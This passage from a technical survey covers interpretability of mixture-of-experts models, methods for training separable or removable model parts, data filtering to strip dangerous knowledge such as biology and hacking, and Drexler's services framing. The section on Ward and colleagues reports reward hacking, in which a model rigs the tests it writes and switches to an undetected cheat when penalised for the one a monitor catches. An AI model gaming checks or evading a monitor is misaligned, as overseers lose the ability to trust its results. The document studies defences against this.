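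The score also ignores tokens routed to other experts. If an expert receives only a tenth of all superscripts and has a neuron that detects them perfectly, it scores 1.0, but a monitor relying on that neuron would miss the other nine-tenths. This matters a good deal for safety monitoring, though it hardly affects whether a clean neuron exists somewhere in the model, which is roughly what Herbst and colleagues wanted to know.

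The effect may still be real. OLMoE-1B-7B has about a million expert neurons, compared with about 350,000 MLP neurons in OLMo-7B, so a concept has more chances of getting its own neuron. A fairer comparison would use separate data to pick the best-scoring expert, rebalance the tokens, and count the cases the router sent to other experts. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size will remain uncertain until someone runs that comparison.

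### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then labelled entire experts. For each of several hundred experts, they collected the 20 passages in which the expert changed the model's activations most and asked a language model to describe what the expert did. In OLMoE, one expert closes brackets in LaTeX and another completes chemical word endings such as "-amine" and "-ase". In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. They conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology.

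Most labels had an F1 above 0.8 when a second language model used them to separate passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. However, half of the test passages activated the expert, so labeling every passage as a match would give an F1 of 0.67. The matching passages also came from the same group of extreme examples that the label was based on.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) retested the labelling method under harder conditions. They used ordinary passages, only 15% of which were positive, and required the context to fit the description. They compared the labelling method with a list of each expert's most frequent tokens and with their own method, which describes each expert using the sparse-autoencoder features that best predict when the router will choose it.

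| Method | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels in the style of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On OLMoE, the labels did worse than a plain list of tokens. For 19% of the experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. RouterInterp did better, but its descriptions explain only part of the routing, and on gpt-oss-20b more than half of its positive predictions were wrong.

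Herbst and colleagues also ran a causal test. They wrote new sentences that should trigger a labelled expert, such as one containing "the elephant in the", and checked whether the expert helped to produce the expected next word, "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out about 80% of the time, but an expert picked at random would be left out 87.5% of the time, so this isn't evidence of specialisation either. The useful finding is that the router usually chose the expert on sentences that matched its label.

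### Unrelated topics in one expert

Lasy and colleagues think most experts have no single subject. They took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's activity, wrote a short description of each feature, and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster, whereas 20 features drawn at random from 50 equal-sized clusters would fall into about 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 clusters.

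The average was 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. One expert responded to instructions for the C preprocessor and to spices and herbs. Another responded to medical conditions and electronic components.

One cluster per expert is a rather strict target. With 50 clusters, anatomy and diseases might fall into different ones, yet most people would still call an expert that covered both a medical specialist. Lasy and colleagues also assign each feature to at most one expert, which could split up a subject that several experts share. Clusters of unequal size, however, would lower the chance figure below 16.6 and narrow the gap between the experts and chance. The experts do seem to have themes, though weak ones.

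A cruder test had a similar result. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 kinds of text, such as program code, physics papers and medical abstracts, through gpt-oss-20b. If some experts handled mainly code, they should have received code tokens at many times the usual rate. A few experts did receive certain kinds of text at much higher rates, but most received each kind at roughly its share of all the tokens, or below it.

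Other work finds experts that matter for a particular language or task, and safety behaviour can also depend on a small number of experts. Lasy and colleagues reply that such results show that an expert is involved in a task, but not that it does nothing else. An expert that runs on much of the Spanish text may still run mostly on other text.

In some layers, a few experts also run on nearly every input. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) groups exam questions into nine subject areas and calls experts a "standing committee" if they rank among the most used in more than 80% of those areas and do so consistently. These experts leave less of the processing to any subject specialists.

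### Clean neurons inside mixed experts

An expert can cover unrelated topics even if each of its neurons responds to only one. Suppose an expert has four neurons, two for spices and two for preprocessor instructions. A probe can detect spices from just one of the spice neurons, so the expert looks clean at the level of neurons. But its inputs are mixed, because the router sends it both recipes and C programs. Real experts have hundreds or thousands of neurons, which leaves room for many such groups.

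The router can send both spices and preprocessor instructions to the same expert simply by using the sum of their directions as its direction for that expert. The expert's score is then high when either is present.

Lasy and colleagues make the same distinction between what an expert's weights represent and what makes the router choose it. This distinction also explains why labels can seem convincing and still fail. The 20 passages with the largest effect may all come from the expert's strongest topic, so a label based on them will describe those passages correctly but give no information about any others.

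Clean neurons would help a developer who wants to read or adjust one concept. Mixed experts would be a problem for a developer who wants to remove a subject by deleting an expert, because the deletion would also affect unrelated subjects. For example, deleting an expert to remove the preprocessor would also remove spices.

### Why a router gains by mixing topics

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training would put spices together with C programs rather than with vegetables.

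Unrelated topics rarely occur on the same token, so they can share an expert's neurons with little interference. In the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension, independent features that are each on 5% of the time clash on 0.25% of inputs. If the second is on half the time that the first is, as might be true of spices and vegetables in recipes, they clash on 2.5%, ten times as often. Features that never occur together never clash. An expert with limited space therefore has less interference if its topics rarely occur together. An expert devoted to cookery would have more, because its features would often be active together, as they are in a crowded narrow model.

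The other reason is load balancing. Suppose a batch of training text is mostly about medicine and there are 64 experts. The penalty pushes the router to send each expert about a sixty-fourth of the tokens, which spreads the medical text across all of them. If the next batch is about law, the legal text is spread across the same experts.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) give a mathematical version of this in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They write each token's activations as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all the tokens in the batch and ξ is what differs between them. They show that, when the scores are small, the balancing penalty is close to its minimum only if μ adds nearly the same amount to every expert's score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect routing. In the earlier example, adding 5 to each of the four scores changes neither their order nor the final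 weights. If the batch is all about medicine, "this is about medicine" is part of μ, so it comes to have almost no effect on routing as the router is trained.

This matters less when each batch covers many subjects. OLMoE trained on batches of about 4 million tokens, which should cover a great many, so the argument applies only if developers compute the penalty over smaller portions, as some do. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which balancing over small portions removed the visible specialisation that appeared with large ones. Wang and colleagues also examined two models trained without this kind of penalty and did not find the router suppressing the shared direction. A developer who wants more specialised experts can therefore change how the model balances its load.

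### Routing and geometry

Wang and colleagues object more generally to treating experts as specialists. Because the router's scores are a linear function of the activations, two tokens with similar activations must get similar scores, and usually go to similar experts. On this view, text on different subjects goes to different experts because the subjects already have different activations, so the router's choices reflect specialisation that is already present in how the model arranges its features.

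Tokens with very different activations can get the same router scores. With 32 experts, the router has only 32 directions, while the activations have thousands of dimensions, so the router ignores any difference between tokens that is perpendicular to all 32 directions. A list of which experts ran therefore contains less information than the activations, and understanding routing should be at least as hard as understanding the activations.

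Wang and colleagues ran three MoE models on solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they recorded the smallest group of experts that handled 80% of the tokens. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, roughly the same share as solutions to different problems written by the same model. The way a solution is written seems to affect routing as much as the mathematics in it does.

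(The 60% would be easier to interpret with a chance figure beside it. If each solution used a random three-quarters of the experts, two solutions would also share 60% by this measure, which divides the experts in both groups by the experts in either.)

Monitoring a model's routing only while it processes the prompt can miss experts that matter when it generates the answer. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was processing them. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%. Once the model began generating its answer, the routing diverged between the two cases, and the removed experts mattered a lot.

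Ye and colleagues agree that single experts mix topics, but find more order in the sequence of experts each token passes through. They followed about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that shared a top-ranked expert at every one of those layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea. In another model, a colon took different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes, or marked a type in Python code.

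This makes sense if each layer's router sorts tokens by a different property. One choice among 32 experts reveals little about a token, but nine choices in a row reveal a lot. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the activations that determines routing does change substantially from layer to layer. The part used at one layer predicted that layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time.

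Paths are harder to label and delete than experts, however. Nine layers of 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, too many for anyone to label. Paths also share experts, so a developer who finds a path for some dangerous subject can't delete it without damaging the other paths that run through the same experts.

### Architectures designed for readable experts

All the models discussed so far have experts designed for performance. Some researchers have instead designed experts to be interpretable, usually by making them much smaller and more numerous.

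In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built language models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so they assembled each expert from two halves, with 512 versions of each half (512 × 512 = 262,144). The number of parameters therefore grows with the square root of the number of experts. Training includes a term that spreads tokens evenly across experts and another that rewards confident routing.

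The better version of Monet was only slightly less capable than dense models. Park and colleagues trained Monet and dense models of similar size on 100 billion tokens each and compared them on eight standard tests. Monet's average score was 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points lower with no examples in the prompt, and 0.7 to 1.7 points lower with five. When they replaced the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, its average fell from 57.1% to 47.3%. Building readable parts into a model from the start may therefore reduce its capability less than inserting an autoencoder afterwards, although most people who use autoencoders only look at the features and leave the model unchanged.

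It is harder to judge whether the experts are as readable as intended. Park and colleagues present one as an expert on chemical compounds, and it responds strongly to the formulas of acids and oxides. But it responds almost as strongly to "Formula F2" in a passage about nutrition, where F2 names a recipe, so it may be detecting capital letters in short codes. Park and colleagues also report that they could remove knowledge of particular subjects or languages, and reduce toxic output, without harming general performance.

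*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which most neurons are off. To test whether width and inactivity make neurons easier to interpret, the researchers first trained small models on records of chess games. The true state of a chess board is known, so they could check how well single neurons matched facts about it. A model with a wide MLP scored 0.53, while a narrower model scored 0.45 even with a sparse autoencoder, at a similar total number of parameters. Making fewer neurons active also usually helped, though the most extreme setting was not always the best.

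These models were all specialists trained only on chess, yet their readability still depended heavily on width and sparsity, as the geometry of interference would suggest.

Ordinary MoE models fall short of this ideal, as Yang and colleagues point out, because most neurons within a chosen expert are active and the router chooses experts only for performance. In their design, MoE-X, the experts use ReLU, which leaves many neurons inactive, and the router favours the experts with the fewest active neurons. Counting these exactly would require running every expert, which routing is meant to avoid, so the router estimates the number. It treats the inputs to an expert's D neurons as draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives about DΦ(μ/σ) active neurons, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For an expert with 1,000 neurons, the estimate is 500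 if μ is zero and about 159 if μ is one standard deviation below zero.

Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2 and that its neurons were more interpretable than sparse-autoencoder features. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much the design would reduce performance at the scale of current models.

Even the smallest possible experts don't all have a recognisable subject. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model whose experts can each write in only one direction, so none can mix several outputs. Judging by the words they promoted, 15% of the experts were clear specialists, in categories such as time, geography, money and emotion.

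Lasy and colleagues note that designs which rely on very many experts use more of them than is best for a given amount of computing power, and more than leading open models have. Monet's experts also share weights. Each expert combines two halves, and each half belongs to 512 experts, so deleting one expert's weights would damage 1,022 others. A developer can have the router avoid that expert instead, but this leaves its weights in the model.

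## Models trained to have separable parts

Deleting an expert from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model removes knowledge from a mix of subjects, because nothing in training makes each expert specialize in one subject. Some researchers have changed the training so that each part does specialize. This could let a developer run one part of a generalist without the rest, or delete a part and be sure that its knowledge is gone from the model. Safe deletion has a much stronger requirement, because the rest of the model must be bad at the subject, while running a part alone only requires that part to be good enough at it.

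### How EMO groups its experts by subject

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a language model whose experts form groups by subject, without using subject labels. Their method relies on most documents being about one subject. During training, all the tokens in a document must choose their experts from the same limited pool, which can differ between documents.

The router calculates its usual weights for every token. The training procedure averages these over the document and pools the d experts with the highest averages. It then sets the other experts' weights to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and sends each token to the k highest-weighted experts in the pool.

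In this invented example, a medical document has three tokens, the pool holds two experts and each token uses one.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "patient" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "fever" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "the" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. In a standard model, "the" would go to expert 3, which might handle short common words in every kind of text. Here it has to go to expert 1, with a rescaled weight of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. Expert 1 therefore learns to process "the" in medical text, and the medical experts depend less on an expert outside their group.

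Limiting each document to a few experts conflicts with load balancing over small batches, which spreads each document's tokens across all the experts. Wang and colleagues found that combining the two made training unstable, so they calculated expert use over many documents at once. The model can then use all its experts about equally overall while using only a few on any one document.

The pool size used in training also matters. In shorter runs, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU when the researchers kept 32 experts, 29.6% when they kept 8 and 33.6% when they kept all of them. Choosing the pool size at random for each document, from 8 up to the full set, raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts, 33.7% with 8 and 38.1% with all of them.

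### How well the parts work alone

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them on each token. Each expert layer has 127 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert that runs on every token. Wang and colleagues trained EMO on a trillion tokens and a standard MoE model with the same architecture on the same data. The two models compare as follows when all the experts are available.

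| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO roughly matched the standard model, as Wang and colleagues say, but it scored lower in four of the five rows, so making its parts separable probably reduced its capability slightly.

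To choose experts for a subject, the researchers ran the model on example questions, averaged the weights the router gave each expert, and kept the experts with the highest averages in each layer. One example was enough if it came with a few worked answers. EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point with 25% of the experts kept and by about 3 with 12.5% kept. The standard model's score fell by roughly 10 and 15 points, respectively. On one arithmetic problem, the standard model with only eight experts per layer repeated the number 2005 until it ran out of space. EMO with eight experts per layer reasoned to the right answer.

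MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The full EMO model scores 42.8%, only 17.8 points higher. Keeping 16 experts lowers its score to 39.9%, which removes about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. A standard model that drops 15 points from 42.4% is only 2.4 points above guessing.

EMO's experts also look more like subject specialists. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts they used, the standard model's groups included prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's included health, US politics and reviews of films and books. This was much clearer in the later layers than in the early ones. On questions that don't belong to any particular subject, small groups of EMO's experts did worse than small models trained from scratch, as one would expect if each group contains knowledge mainly of its own subject.

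A developer may be able to update the parts separately. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a group of 32 experts and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but not to the level of the fine-tuned group on its own. They also took a finished standard model and trained it with the pool rule for a final 50 billion tokens. With 32 experts, that model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO, so developers can add some separability late in training.

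### Why a working part doesn't prove removal

These experiments show that a small group of experts is enough to handle a subject, but not that the subject is confined to that group. Even if EMO answers medical questions nearly as well with only the 32 experts most associated with medicine as with all of them, the remaining 95 might still answer many of those questions on their own.

The random pool size makes this a real possibility. If it varies evenly between 8 and 127, the average pool has about 67 experts, and about four documents in five have a pool of more than 32. Most medical documents could therefore have trained experts outside the top 32. The router may still have sent their tokens to the same few experts, but the training rule did not require it. Random pool sizes make EMO flexible, but they probably also make it harder to remove a subject from the model.

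Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in an app for children, or restrict access to biomedical experts that someone could misuse, but they don't report testing either idea. A proper test would delete the experts most specialized in medicine, ask the remaining model medical questions, and then measure how much training on medical text it takes to restore the ability.

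### Parts trained on labelled subjects

An older way to get separable experts is to sort the training data by subject first. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025) both train experts on chosen domains, such as mathematics or code, and merge them into one MoE model. Wang and colleagues object that this requires labels for the whole training set, that many documents don't fit neatly under one label, and that a fixed list of domains makes the model less flexible and less capable. They did not directly compare EMO with either method.

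Labels have an advantage over EMO for removal because the developer has a record of which data trained which expert, and doesn't have to infer an expert's subject from the router's behaviour. But any errors in the labels carry over to the record.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) showed in *Gradient Routing* that this can fail badly in a related design called DEMix. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with one expert for stories that mention forests or trees and another for the rest, then deleted the forest expert. This worked when every forest story had a label. When some labels were missing, deleting the forest expert made the model better at predicting forest stories. The unlabelled forest stories had gone to the other expert, which had much more training overall and had learned about forests from them.

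### Sending knowledge to removable weights

Cloud and colleagues' method, gradient routing, lets the developer decide in advance which weights will hold what the model learns about a subject. Each training example produces a gradient, which specifies how to change every weight to reduce the error on that example. Gradient routing blocks parts of the gradient depending on what the example is about. An example about viruses might change only the weights set aside for viruses, although the whole network is still used to make the prediction.

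In one experiment, researchers let the token "California" train a model's middle layers only through the first coordinate of their activations. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which had received no special treatment. Adding a single number to the coordinate steered the model towards writing about California. The method lets a developer put a concept in a known place without making the model narrower. However, nothing kept other concepts from using the same coordinate, so the method doesn't guarantee low interference.

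The spread from California to Oregon is an example of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Their explanation is that labelled examples build up useful features in the chosen weights. Those features then help predict related, unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

For example, suppose a model's prediction is K + R, where K is a weight the developer will keep and R is one the developer will delete. Both start at 0, and the correct prediction for biology text is 1. Training on labelled biology text changes only R, raising it to 0.9. Training on unlabelled biology text then changes both weights equally, but the remaining error is only 0.1, so K rises to just 0.05. Deleting R therefore removes almost all of the model's knowledge of biology. If the model had trained on the unlabelled text first, K would have reached 0.5.

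When labels were incomplete in the forest experiment, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than any other method, including leaving the labelled stories out of training. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more data.

The same problem appeared in a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers and then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on a collection of hazardous biology texts but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. A little further training repaired most of this damage. After that training and a brief attempt to retrain the model on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it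 on web text. The difference remained when the researchers ignored the 20 routed tokens, so the method had affected more than the model's ability to predict those tokens.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced an improved version of the method, called selective gradient masking. It sets aside a small share of each layer's weights as removable and divides the training data into three groups.

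| Training text | When the model predicts | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All weights take part | Removable weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Removable weights are set to zero | Kept weights only |
| Unlabelled | All weights take part | All weights |

After training, the developer permanently sets the removable weights to zero. The step in the middle row prepares the model for this by training it without those weights. The 2024 method blocked gradients as they passed through a layer's activations, which also distorted the signal for earlier layers. The new version calculates the full gradient and then discards the changes to the kept weights.

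Their main experiment removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. A classifier labelled each article by topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science (the strict filter).

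The table shows how much computing power an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss, as a share of what the researchers used. A low figure for biology means the removal worked.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

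Masking removed the most biology. It kept far more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but much less than the weak filter. It also weakened general knowledge by about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained on other articles in place of the biology ones. Masking is still much more compute-efficient than the 2024 version it replaces, which ended training with losses that the weak filter had reached after a fifth of its training.

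Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text to teach them biology again. An ordinary model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's representation of a subject, recovered its original biology loss after 13 million tokens of biology. The model trained on weakly filtered data needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models needed 92 million each. That is about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data, which suggests that most of the masked model's biology knowledge was gone. The results also show that masking protects about as well as never training on biology, and that neither stops someone who has the weights and enough biology text.

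The advantage of masking should be largest when labels are missing. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the part of the model meant to hold Spanish, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on less than 1 million Spanish tokens. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. Larger models retained less Spanish from the unlabelled text, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers didn't apply the correction they used elsewhere to stop models with deleted parts from looking worse than they are.

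### What the shared layers still carry

In EMO, only the non-shared experts are separable. Every medical document in the training data also trained the attention layers, the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token) and the shared expert. These stay in the model whichever experts a developer deletes. The tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL suggested that attention helps recall facts, though less than the MLPs do. Attention can also copy information from the prompt, so a model without medical experts could still use a medical textbook that a user pastes in.

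A developer who wanted cleaner separation could try leaving out EMO's shared expert. Wang and colleagues say the shared expert improves performance, but their results are mixed. In short runs with a fixed pool of 32, the version without it scored slightly higher on MMLU when they kept between 8 and 64 experts, and lower only when they kept all of them.

Selective gradient masking treats shared layers more strictly. In the Wikipedia experiment, labelled biology text could not change the embeddings or the attention heads that would remain after deletion. As a result, the model was poor at biology even before the researchers deleted anything. It had learned only as much biology as an ordinary model would with 15% of the computing power, so a developer couldn't offer the full model to medical researchers as a capable generalist.

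Shilov and colleagues also let biology text update the embeddings and the second half of each MLP, and made the removable part larger. The model's biology performance before deletion rose from 15% to 70% on the same scale. After deletion, 12% remained, compared with 1% under the strict rule. Several settings changed at once, but we would expect this result if shared layers hold some of the knowledge. More sharing would then improve the generalist but make removal less complete.

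None of these studies measured interference. The parts share the same activations, as in ordinary mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, so separating the weights doesn't add dimensions for representing concepts. The main benefit is that removing a part leaves the model without the knowledge stored there.

Knowing where a model stores a subject could still help with monitoring. Cloud and colleagues suggest watching for activity in the part reserved for a dangerous ability, and Wang and colleagues suggest looking more closely when a mathematics question activates experts for creative writing. Neither idea has been tested experimentally yet.

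### Removing a behaviour instead of a subject

Developers can also add removable weights after a model's main training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used them against reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing what the developer wanted. They added two small sets of new neurons to a trained model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor caught the model cheating, training on that attempt changed only the removable neurons.

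The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in an arithmetic game where the model also writes the test that checks its answer. The monitor could recognise only one way of rigging the test. When they penalised the model for getting caught, it stopped using that trick and rigged the test in another way on about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, it used the detectable trick on up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never cheated after they deleted the removable neurons. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

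A test on Qwen3-32B used recorded attempts at programming tasks, where only a fifth of the cheating attempts were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with routing did not cheat on any of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest attempts cheated on about 30%. Without such a prompt, cheating rates were low for most methods, and routing made little visible difference. Each result comes from a single training run.

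In the bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues had found that unlabelled Spanish text changed the removable weights much more strongly than English text did. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in small test models and found only weak evidence of absorption. The arithmetic game result has a simpler explanation than absorption, which is that once a model scores perfectly with one method, training puts little pressure on it to learn another. This would not keep a model from learning a subject that appears in its training text whether or not the model needs it.

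Deleting the removable neurons can also remove useful skills that ended up in them, and it can leave undetected cheating in the model if that cheating doesn't resemble the detected kind.

### Leaving the data out

The simplest alternative is to leave the unwanted material out of training. Developers usually filter whole documents, so they lose useful text when only a few sentences are dangerous. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter that caught 98% of hazardous biology material but discarded more than 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was hazardous.

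Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in web text. The researchers then either let the model read those tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

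For the same damage to medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering documents did. Replacing medical tokens left the largest model with the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30, close to the 4–5% that Shilov and colleagues found for their two filters. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but did about as well as an unfiltered model outside medicine and biology.

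This makes the case for masking less clear. Shilov and colleagues compared it only with filters that remove whole articles, so we don't know whether it would beat a good token filter. They also argue that filtering becomes less reliable as models grow, because a large model can learn from the few examples that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Both could be right if the effect of model size depends on how many examples the filter misses, since even a large model may learn little when very few get through.

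Relearning was slow here too. To restore the largest model's medical knowledge, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token replacement as after RMU. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many. That advantage is much smaller than in the Wikipedia experiment, so these ratios depend a lot on the set-up.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can refuse requests about a subject it has never learned. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The model trained with token replacement refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. A probe distinguished medical tokens from other tokens nearly as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered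 one.

Their explanation is that the model only has to detect that a subject is unfamiliar. This helps with monitoring narrow models, but only at a coarse level. Probes on the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model like this could refuse questions on a whole subject, but it probably couldn't reliably tell a doctor's question about a toxin from a poisoner's.

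### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Medical knowledge consists largely of facts, most of which appear in recognisably medical text. Hacking is harder to filter out, as the Chinese company Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot launched the model in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Moonshot removed it from both the text and the reinforcement learning exercises, and aimed to preserve general programming skill.

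On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model can still exploit most of the flaws. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the roughly 57-point gain that the upgrade would have brought without them.

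Part of the reason may be that K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which may have learned about cyberattacks in its own training. The filter may also have missed relevant material. But even a perfect filter would have trouble here, because exploiting a flaw mostly takes skills that good programmers need and ordinary programming data teaches, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does on unusual inputs, and trying things until one works.

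Cloud and colleagues call such abilities entangled, and hope gradient routing could isolate a smaller set of dangerous skills than a filter would have to remove. They accept that some damage to related skills may be unavoidable. A developer could confine what a model learns from descriptions of attacks to removable weights, but would have to keep what it learns from ordinary code. A narrow coding model would have the same problem, because its users want it to find security flaws.

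## Narrow models joined by tools and planners

Removing a subject from one large model is difficult, so a developer might instead train a separate model for each subject and connect them. In this composite system, a planner usually divides a job into parts and sends each part to a suitable model or program. The fourth premise of the safety argument is that narrow models keep their advantages when combined this way.

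### General ability from bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service performs a particular task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, with limited time and resources. Drexler calls the eventual collection Comprehensive AI Services and offers it as an alternative to a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent that would improve itself and pursue open-ended goals in the world.

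The collection can be general even though its parts are not, because one of its services is to develop new ones. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space, with each service covering a region of it. A request that no service covers goes to a system that trains a new model for it. If that fails, a research system that is slower and uses more resources looks for new architectures, training methods and data. The collection could match requests with services by representing both as vectors and picking the service closest to the request, much as a router picks experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model.

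Some services would be agents. A driverless car, for example, has to plan and act, but its goal is limited to the journey. In an earlier talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler describes a military planning service that could offer commanders several strategies with different risks to civilians and let them choose. He expects leaders to want this arrangement because they would rather not hand over their power.

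Drexler also expects strong optimisation to keep services focused on their tasks. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers gave up passenger space to make it faster. Similarly, if developers penalise a model for using computing power, training should remove abilities that the task doesn't need. This argument is reasonable for abilities unrelated to the task, but optimisation gives little protection when a dangerous ability is nearly the same as a useful one, as with hacking and programming.

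### Narrow tasks with broad knowledge

Drexler's services have narrow tasks but can have broad knowledge. His main example is translation. To translate chemistry textbooks, novels and sports reports well, a system has to know something about chemistry, human motives and sport, but it still only translates. Google's multilingual translation system, which Drexler cites, handled 12 language pairs with one network and represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages.

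He accepts that restricting what each part knows could improve safety, but thinks some tasks need integrated knowledge of the human world. He also expects developers to let services share knowledge whenever this improves them. For example, a model for chemistry textbooks might use what another model has learned about mathematics.

Comprehensive AI Services could therefore consist entirely of models that store as many overlapping features as today's generalists. The safety benefits that Drexler claims come mostly from limiting tasks, testing each part separately, and controlling what information each part receives. None of these measures requires a model to have less interference. A system that also keeps each model's concepts narrow is stricter than his design and has to give up some of the shared knowledge he wants services to have.

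### Would one agent do better?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler, partly agrees with it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he expects AI services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

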